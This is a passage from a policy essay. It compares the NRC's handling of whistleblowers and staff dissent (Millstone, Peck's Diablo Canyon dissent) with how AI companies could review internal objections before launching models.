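These rules did not prevent serious retaliation at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In the 1990s, workers who reported problems there said they were harassed, and some lost their jobs. One engineer, George Galatis, spent years objecting to the way the plant moved hot spent fuel into its storage pool. The case became a national scandal in early March 1996, and by the end of that month all three reactors were shut down. The NRC ordered the owner to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and to pay an independent firm to oversee it. The following year, the NRC fined the owner $2.1 million for many safety violations.

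The NRC's greatest advantage at Millstone was its power to keep the reactors shut. A large plant loses money every day it stands idle, and the NRC examined how Millstone treated its employees before letting it restart. California's attorney general can seek a fine from an AI company under SB 53, but has no licence to withhold.

The NRC also has a procedure for disagreements among its own staff. An employee who thinks the agency has made a mistake can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of people who did not work on the decision reviews the opinion, and the employee can suggest candidates for one of the seats. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides in writing, and the employee can appeal to the top of the agency. This resembles NASA's formal dissent but adds the review panel.

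Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. New research had found that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its owner had assumed, and Peck argued that it should stop operating until the owner showed that its equipment met the terms of its licence. The panel disagreed. The NRC rejected his appeal in September 2014, and the plant kept running.

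Peck got a reasoned written answer from people who had studied his argument, which is more than most of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed could expect. His appeal was rejected, but one rejection isn't enough to tell whether the panel was biased or right. The procedure also took more than a year, while an evaluator at an AI company may have two days. Even with this procedure in place, some NRC employees have said in the agency's own surveys that they expect a formal dissent to damage their careers.

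An AI company could copy the panel more easily than the licensing system. The panel would have to work much faster, perhaps with reviewers chosen before each launch, and the company would have to wait for their answer before launching.
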